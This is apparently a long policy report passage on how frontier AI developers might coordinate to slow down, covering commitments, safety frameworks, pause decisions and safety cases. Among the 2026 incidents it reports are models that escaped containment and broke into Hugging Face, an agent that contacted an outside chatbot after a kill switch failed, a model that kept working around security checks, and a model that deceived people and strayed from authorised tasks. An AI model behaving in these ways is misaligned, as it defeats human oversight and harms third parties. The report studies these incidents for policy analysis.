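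The Asilomar AI Principles had even less enforcement behind them. In January 2017, AI researchers at a Future of Life Institute meeting in Asilomar agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. Under one, called "Race Avoidance", teams that develop AI should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was among those who signed the principles.

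Everyone could sign this principle because it left the difficult questions open. The industry had no agreed safety standards in 2017, so nobody could say which precautions a team must not skip. Nobody was responsible for checking, and a team that broke the principle would lose nothing except perhaps some respect. Askell and colleagues call such statements "admittedly still abstract", but think they help by showing each signatory that the others share its concern. This helps in a stag hunt, where a little more trust can be enough for teams to cooperate, but hardly at all in a prisoner's dilemma.

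### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

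A careful leader that believed this promise could spend extra months on safety without fearing that OpenAI would use the time to overtake it. In the stag hunt, the promise reduces the leader's risk from cooperating, and OpenAI gives up nothing until the condition is met.

Nobody seems to have tested the condition. OpenAI has not announced that any project meets it, and the Charter names no outside judge, so the company decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI. Anthropic is the obvious candidate because it has long presented itself as the more responsible of the leading companies (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). But OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is not careful enough, or that OpenAI will reach AGI first. In a close race, which is the most dangerous kind, every company can sincerely believe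 that it is ahead. The clause applies most clearly when OpenAI is far behind and has little left to give up.

OpenAI has at least not withdrawn the promise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites it again as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a comparison by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, lists it as still in place along with the rest of the Charter. But Altman explicitly reserved the right to change course in the principles he published in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*. A rival would be unwise to plan its precautions around a promise that OpenAI alone interprets. OpenAI could make the promise much more useful by naming an outside judge and specifying what evidence would count.

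### Staged release

OpenAI came closer to creating a working norm with its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. In a *staged release*, a developer publishes a weaker version of a model first and watches for misuse before publishing a stronger one. OpenAI released the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the model with a few research partners so outsiders could study it before the full release. Askell and colleagues mention that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington ran a similar experiment with Grover, their own family of language models.

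OpenAI could protect the norm only through persuasion. That June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August two researchers from Brown University published their own copy, three months before OpenAI released the original. They argued that anyone with modest funds could do the same.

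The Decoder reports that Altman now considers the fears about GPT-2 overblown, but credits the episode with leading to OpenAI's strategy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing gradually stronger models and learning from how people use them. Waiting nine months was probably easier because OpenAI was not yet selling access to its language models, so it lost no customers.

A company can also follow this norm perfectly while an unreleased model helps to build its successor.

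### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) believes that competition can spread good practices and calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, the market gives its rivals reasons to copy it. Rivals can adopt the company's published safety methods, and its detailed risk reports help the public judge the other companies. Amodei stresses that the term does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

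The most concrete part of Amodei's account is recruitment. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

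In the stag hunt, recruitment could make developers much more willing to be careful. Suppose that when one developer is careful and the other careless, the careful one attracts recruits worth 0.5 from the other. Being careful alone is then worth 0.5 instead of 0, and being careless alone is worth 1.5 instead of 2. A developer now does better by being careful if the chance that its rival is careful is above 1/4, rather than above 1/2. Recruitment could also solve the prisoner's dilemma if the recruits were worth more than 1. If they are worth 1.5, a developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2.5 against a careful rival and 1.5 instead of 1 against a careless one.

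People outside Anthropic can't easily tell how valuable such recruits are. The evidence is the recollection of a chief executive whose company benefits from the story, and the essay includes no count of the practices that spread this way. The method also works only for practices that candidates can see and care about. Candidates may notice that a company publishes risk reports, but hardly any will know whether it delayed an internal experiment to study an odd result, even though the delay could matter more.

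Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy, because the leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes this as the main objection. It argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in order to race to the top as well, and so encourages others to run both races. That is a bad trade if the safety standards at the "top" are still woefully inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, so Anthropic could set an example from second place.

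Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story but worries that it could produce false signals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic might cite a practice they don't much care about, and other companies would then overestimate its importance. Talented people attracted by a company's reputation for safety also help the company move faster, so the reputation can help it lead the race that the reputation was supposed to make less dangerous.

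The disagreement between Amodei and Mowshowitz depends largely on how much sooner dangerous AI arrives because Anthropic competes at the frontier, and how much safer its rivals have become by copying it. Neither of them has measured these quantities. Amodei cites occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

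### What a public statement can change

Employees have influence because developers compete for a small number of skilled people. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. The staff were not asking for more caution, however, and many owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

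In July 2026, the 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back international work on ways to control how fast automated AI development advances. About a third of them, 394, worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose that two developers in the stag hunt would both like to be careful, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will be, so both cut corners. A confidential survey at each company wouldn't change this, because neither would see the other's results. If senior people at both companies sign the same public statement, each company can raise its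 estimate and know that the other has done so too.

Staff at Google and OpenAI had used the same reasoning in February, in an open letter supporting Anthropic while the US Department of War was pressuring AI companies. They wrote that the attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter could not bind their employers. The Decoder reported that by April OpenAI was facing criticism over its own deal with the Pentagon.

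The July statement has a similar limit. It made it common knowledge that many insiders want a way to slow down together, but also that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Knowing about that pressure may confirm a developer's suspicion that its rivals will keep racing until an agreement exists. Schulman would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

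Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, and several companies' chief scientists signed it. Signing was therefore fairly safe for staff, and we can't infer much from it about what they would do if their employer disagreed with them. But the executives' support makes the statement better evidence of what the companies themselves might accept.

### Resigning in public

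Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 cost him more. Axios reported that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. People can reasonably suspect that a company's warnings are advertising, since calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful, but it is harder to suspect this of someone who gives up money to deliver the warning.

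Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and Huamani reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon's complaint was mostly about the effects of competition. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that people under pressure to race have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process".

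Two senior colleagues supported him publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced models, added that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

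Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the frontier companies since 2023. The earlier ones had not stopped the race. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention rose much further this time and that chief executives were calling for a slowdown within days. Coxon does not deserve all the credit, because the July break-ins had already alarmed people and Altman had talked about pacing before the resignation. More departures followed. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants.

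### Staying or leaving

In October the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, published an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. Bengio (2026) urged those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work inside them is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned about self-deception. For years he had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and others would find solutions in time, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

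These people could join LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. This option makes his advice more practical, but it also means he is recruiting for his own organization.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) accepts that safety researchers have real reasons to stay at AI companies, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Someone has to test each model while it can still be changed, and outsiders usually see it too late. Hubinger's warning carried weight partly because he still worked at Anthropic. Benton adds that many safety researchers fear less conscientious people will replace them if they leave.

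That fear is reasonable for someone whose judgement could stop a bad decision, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who mainly makes models more capable. If such people were easy to replace, companies would have no reason to change their practices to attract them, and Amodei's race to the top would not work. Anyone who believes in the race to the top should therefore expect mass resignations to hurt the companies.

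Staying also depends on the employer's tolerance. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. Balesni had been coordinating work between companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they say that they acted within the company's norms and that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side of the dispute. But if staff no longer know which conversations with outsiders are allowed, some will avoid all of them, and cooperation between companies depends on those conversations.

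In an interview with *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described another danger of staying. Many colleagues had accepted that the race was happening anyway, so they just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. In the stag hunt, this attitude amounts to assuming that a rival will almost certainly be careless, and under that assumption carelessness is the best choice. If everyone reasons this way, the race continues even though most of the people in it would rather slow down.

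Benton took a middle course. He left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news and was about to join METR, which assesses AI companies from outside. He thinks the technical means to hold AI progress to its present pace can be built, but that political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that restrain themselves together. He doubts that political will can develop while the public cannot see what the companies are doing, so he wants to show that independent checks are possible.

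## Promises to stop at a danger threshold

Most of the promises that AI companies have made since 2023 depend on what their own models can do, whereas OpenAI's Charter promise depends on how close a rival is to success. The newer promises are usually *if-then commitments*, in which a company agrees to apply named safeguards or stop if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, gave an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get that help.

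### How an if-then commitment works

1. **Name a dangerous capability.** The developer describes a way that a model could cause a catastrophe, and works out what the model would have to be able to do.
2. **Set a threshold.** It decides how much of that ability is too much, and chooses tests that would show a model getting close.
3. **Test at stated moments.** METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically plan tests during training, before deployment and after it.
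4. **Apply safeguards.** If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds the protections it named, such as tighter security for the weights or filters on what customers can ask.
5. **Stop if they fall short.** The developer holds back the release, or halts training, until the safeguards are good enough.

A model can cross a danger threshold between two tests, so the developer needs a safety margin. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set its warning tests so that a model would fail them about a sixfold increase in effective compute before it became dangerous. If a model trained with 1 unit just passes, the danger lies at about 6 units or more, and the next test comes before that, at 4 units. If Anthropic had tested only at every eightfold increase, the model could have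 become dangerous before the next test.

The second step is hard because no single score separates a model that helps a novice "significantly" from one that helps a little, and a negative result may only mean that the test was poor. Companies have partly dealt with this by acting when they can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold, rather than waiting for proof that it has.

### Why promise beforehand

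People who disagree about the danger can still agree to stop at a threshold. Someone who thinks AI will never help anyone build a weapon can accept strict rules for a model that does, because they expect the rules never to apply. Karnofsky also thought such promises could let companies prepare safeguards for specific dangers without slowing down work that turned out to be harmless.

The other advantage is that the company decides before it has a product to lose. Let D be the cost of a delay, h the loss the company expects to suffer if it goes ahead, and B the cost of breaking its word, through staff who leave, customers who lose trust or officials who take an interest. Without a promise, a selfish company stops only if h > D. With one, it stops if

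h + B > D

Suppose a delay would cost a company $400 million and it expects going ahead to cost $300 million, so it goes ahead. If breaking a promise to stop would cost another $150 million, it stops. But if it can rewrite the promise first, and the embarrassment would cost only $20 million, it goes ahead. The value of such a promise therefore depends heavily on how easily the company can change it, and every company discussed below can change its own.

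### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in them what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. OpenAI described the commitments as consistent with steps it had already taken, such as adopting its Preparedness Framework the year before.

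The commitments were voluntary and let each company choose its own thresholds, but they made safety frameworks normal. By late 2025, twelve companies had published one, including several that had shown little interest in the idea before the Seoul summit.

### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

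| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Release, with a separate review before internal deployment | Release at the "High" threshold, and development too at "Critical" | Release, and large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| Who decides | Company leaders, with the board and a trust overseeing | Company leaders, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
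| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | No firm duty to stop alone | OpenAI may relax its requirements, on four conditions | Google DeepMind may decline to apply some safeguards alone |

Only OpenAI's framework ties its top threshold, Critical, directly to a halt in development. At that threshold, the company must stop development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that if safeguards weren't ready, it might put development on hold or instead adopt extra protocols, such as more precise tests.

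Insiders make the decision in every case. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, describes Anthropic as escalating high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on that board. The trustees are probably the most independent people in the table, but they still depend on what the company tells them.

The clauses about rivals matter most in a race. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger to the world had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind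 was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its framework, which said that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

A decent argument for these clauses is that withholding a dangerous model prevents less harm if anyone can already use another one. But one careless release could weaken the promises of every company that has such a clause. A company under pressure would also be tempted to overstate how dangerous its rival's model was.

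OpenAI wrote a separate framework for European and Californian law. It applies to released models, and to internal models only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model at a higher level needed stronger protection before Anthropic could continue training or release it.

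The promise had its first real test in May 2025 and worked reasonably well. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model under the company's third level of safeguards. It did not need to pause because the safeguards were ready. However, eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level so that the safeguards no longer had to protect the model's weights against some sophisticated insiders. A critic could say the company weakened the standard because it could not meet the original one in time.

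Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. In version 3.0 of the policy, it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put most of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

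Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that halting training would not have helped anyone while competitors kept going. The company argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also admitted that its tests often gave ambiguous results, which made it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

These are serious reasons, and the race models in this report support the first one. But the competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and the promise was mainly meant to hold once stopping became difficult. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without clear thresholds, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

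Anthropic (2026) lists four further revisions between then and July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records the changes, which include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company can also change the goals in its roadmap, but it keeps a public archive of the old ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company met one of its goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters.

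In October Anthropic announced that rules on dangerous releases might need an accompanying policy on the speed of research, and planned a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November it activated part of its scaling policy shortly before selling shares to the public. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute condemned the company that month for racing towards AI that can build itself. Under its 2023 promise, Anthropic would then have faced the question of whether to pause, but its present policy allows it to respond with a risk report.

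### How the frameworks score

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and applied them to the twelve published frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

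The scores ran from 8% to 35%. In ratings SaferAI had released in July, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. According to the study, a company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve documents for each criterion would still score only 52%.

Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, and few had a systematic way to look for unforeseen dangers. Most also did not specify in their if-then commitments the capability at which they would pause development.

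Strict grading can make any company look bad, and some of the criteria may not suit a technology this new. Nobody can reliably calculate the annual probability that a model escapes, so a company that published a figure might score higher without making anyone safer. The study also graded documents rather than conduct, and a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or behave better than its framework requires.

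*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a paper from March 2026, argues that companies have concentrated on preventing disasters and have done little to prepare a joint response for when prevention fails. Higher scores would not fix this problem, which the paper traces to incentives. Suppose an emergency procedure would cost one company 10 to set up and would benefit each of five companies by 4. The total benefit would be 20, but the company that pays would get back only 4, so nobody sets it up. The paper draws remedies from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, including shared protocols and a permanent place for companies to coordinate.

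Four months later OpenAI had such an emergency. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was working out its internal policies as it went.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

The emergency was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Models that had escaped from an internal OpenAI test broke in, and they also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems. 日本時事新聞 reported that a research model OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible. A framework that only governs releases would not have applied to it. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, while the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated independently. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

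It first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely resume.

A month later, on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Its earlier models had reached only "High". The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required this slowdown.

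On 18 August the company disclosed that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that, in addition to the delays, the new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

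This was less than a full halt, because OpenAI let some Astra training continue where it met the new requirements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development once it reached Critical. OpenAI could fairly say that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and that it had now specified some. But OpenAI wrote those safeguards and judged them adequate itself, all within days. According to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, five weeks after the warning, and customers used it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

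The second pause began on 20 September, the day an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers between those models and the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has since built, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

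During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision but does not find it reassuring that internal alarms were needed to prompt it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

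### Did the promises cause the stops?

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | Earlier promise that applied |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, July | The break-in | No capability threshold |
| Part of the work on Astra, 7 August | Test results | The Critical threshold |
| Reinforcement learning for two weeks, disclosed 18 August | The break-in and the test results | The Critical threshold, for Astra only |
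| Training and evaluation of the top models, 20 September to 1 October | A new breach | No capability threshold |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | A demand for stronger evidence of alignment, new in August |

The August slowdown on Astra is the best evidence that promises work. Astra had harmed nobody, and without a written threshold its test results might have looked like a selling point. OpenAI had defined its Critical threshold long before, when it had no such model and nothing to lose by being strict. The company also chose to announce the finding the next day, which made it harder to carry on quietly.

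However, OpenAI was already on alert. It would probably not have reacted the same way to the same scores in June, and the broader training pause went further than the framework required. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but conceded that the break-in had made the work more urgent.

Axios noted that every major laboratory had recently reported cyber incidents, but described only OpenAI as pausing some of its work. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI had both an incident and a model at its highest threshold, which is consistent with the threshold having made some difference. But its incident may have been worse than the others, and one company is a small sample.

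Incidents clearly did more than thresholds to prompt the other stops. OpenAI had also once suspended internal use of a new long-running model after it kept working around security checks, and no threshold forced that decision either. These stops were responses to models' behavior, whereas the frameworks mostly measure capabilities. A company that relied only on capability thresholds would have had no rule for a fairly ordinary research model that broke into somebody else's computers.

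GPT-6.1 Astra falls somewhere in between. After the July incident, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence that its models behave as intended, and six weeks later this model did not meet the requirement. The new rule appears to have stopped the release before any customer had used the model, at a cost in revenue. Learning from an incident in this way may be the most realistic way for promises to work, though it depends on the first incident being small enough to learn from.

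### Safety cases before more training

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines that would shift the burden of proof to developers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity is acceptably safe.

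A safety case requires a developer to show that its system is safe before continuing, whereas a plain if-then commitment lets it continue unless its tests find danger. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after one of them, Piper Alpha, exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Operators had to explain to a regulator how a platform could fail and why their precautions were enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to do something similar.

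A safety case for AI can rest on several kinds of argument. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four in *Safety Cases* (2024).

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Controls such as isolation and monitoring would stop it from causing one.
- The model is trustworthy, so it would not cause one although it could.
- Other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

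The first argument is by far the easiest to support, and companies relied on it for years. OpenAI can no longer make that argument about Astra and cyberattacks, so it has to argue from control or trustworthiness. The September breach and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra show how each can fail.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's procedure. The team that wants to train a model writes a case explaining how the training discourages bad behaviour and how the company isolates and monitors the model. A colleague outside the team then writes a *dissent report* that identifies holes in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.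 The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if somebody discovers a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole.

Letting any one reviewer stop a run is a sensible rule when the step may be impossible to undo. If three reviewers each have a 40% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judge independently, the chance that at least one stops the run is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If two of the three had to agree to stop it, the chance would be 35%. The real benefit is smaller because the reviewers work for the same company and will tend to miss the same things.

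OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings surprises. By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, or from staff use to release. Its stated policy is to stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

### Westover's objections

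In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) first objects that safety cases slow development too late. A driver heading for a cliff would be foolish to plan on stopping at the edge, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Westover imagines a magic box that infallibly shows whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. A company that stopped only when the box showed harm could still develop a method powerful enough to be dangerous if stolen. The box would give no warning, because the company would have deployed nothing.

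Waiting also makes it harder to reach agreements with rivals and foreign governments, which have little reason to believe a company that says it will stop once things become dangerous. A company that slows down today is more credible because it has already given something up. If everyone waits for a failed safety case, the failure may come without warning and leave too little time to negotiate.

OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection. Westover objects to rules that block the deployment of dangerous models, while OpenAI would require a case before each reinforcement learning run, often months earlier. This is an improvement, and it fits the view in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), that risks now emerge during development. But by then pretraining has already produced weights worth stealing,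 and a case about one training run does not cover the theft of research ideas. A developer could also ask for a case before pretraining, but that case would rely on forecasts about a model that doesn't exist yet, and such forecasts have often been poor.

The other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects companies to rely on loose judgements instead, and auditors to face pressure to accept them. Development would then continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

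Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example of such a judgement. One of the eight main claims in its argument about misalignment is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this partly on the fact that its earlier models did not seem to have it. Another claim is that if such misalignment does exist, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The company acknowledges weak points in the argument, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A reader could accept every claim and still not know whether the remaining risk was one in a hundred or one in a million.

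Arguments of this kind also get weaker as they depend on more claims. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true, and each is 95% likely, the conclusion is only 77% likely. Backup safeguards can strengthen the argument. If two barriers each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together only 1% of the time. But one capable model may defeat both barriers in the same way, so the failure rates can't simply be multiplied. Feakins, Habli and Morgan come from safety engineering and law, where people have written safety cases for decades. Their paper *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have sketched so far.

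The best reply to Westover is that a safety case is supposed to fail when nobody can make a good one. If no convincing argument exists, as Westover claims, an honest reviewer would have to refuse approval, and the run would stop. The requirement would then amount to a pause until the science improves, which is close to what Westover wants. Even a weak case is useful because it puts the assumptions in writing, where critics can attack them. Westover agrees that risk assessment is worth doing, but mainly doubts that it alone should determine how fast development goes, and would rather immediately limit the use of new models and of computing power for AI research.

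That reply depends on honest reviewers, and older industries show how reviews can fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. Experts had finished its safety case the year before. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. The failure didn't require anyone to lie, because the people involved thought they already knew the aircraft was safe. The staff of an AI company might think the same of their models after a long run of them caused no disaster.

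OpenAI seems to recognise that competition adds to the pressure on reviewers. Altman and colleagues propose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at a series of shared thresholds before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

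Within OpenAI, much depends on the dissent report, because it is the only part of the procedure whose author has the job of finding fault. That author must be willing to harshly criticise a project that their own managers want to finish. Within weeks of publishing the guidelines, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The three warned in a letter that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

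## Slowing down together

A company that stops work alone may fall behind a rival that continues. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that when one frontier developer finds a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model, all frontier developers should halt related work until that developer has analysed the danger and added safeguards.

### How one failed test would stop everyone

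1. **Test.** Developers, or outsiders working with them, test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons.
2. **Stop alone.** A developer whose model fails the tests stops training it, and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. **Stop together.** The other developers hear about the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. **Investigate.** The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
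5. **Resume.** Everyone starts again only after meeting set safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would restrict customers' access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research so that nobody could quickly copy the dangerous ability. They can't restrict a model once anyone can download its weights, so Alaga and Schuett advise participants not to publish frontier weights. They also repeat advice from earlier work that developers should plan other uses for chips left idle by the pause and avoid promising release dates.

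In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. But the question was about a developer's own models, and a company may feel differently about stopping when a rival's model fails.

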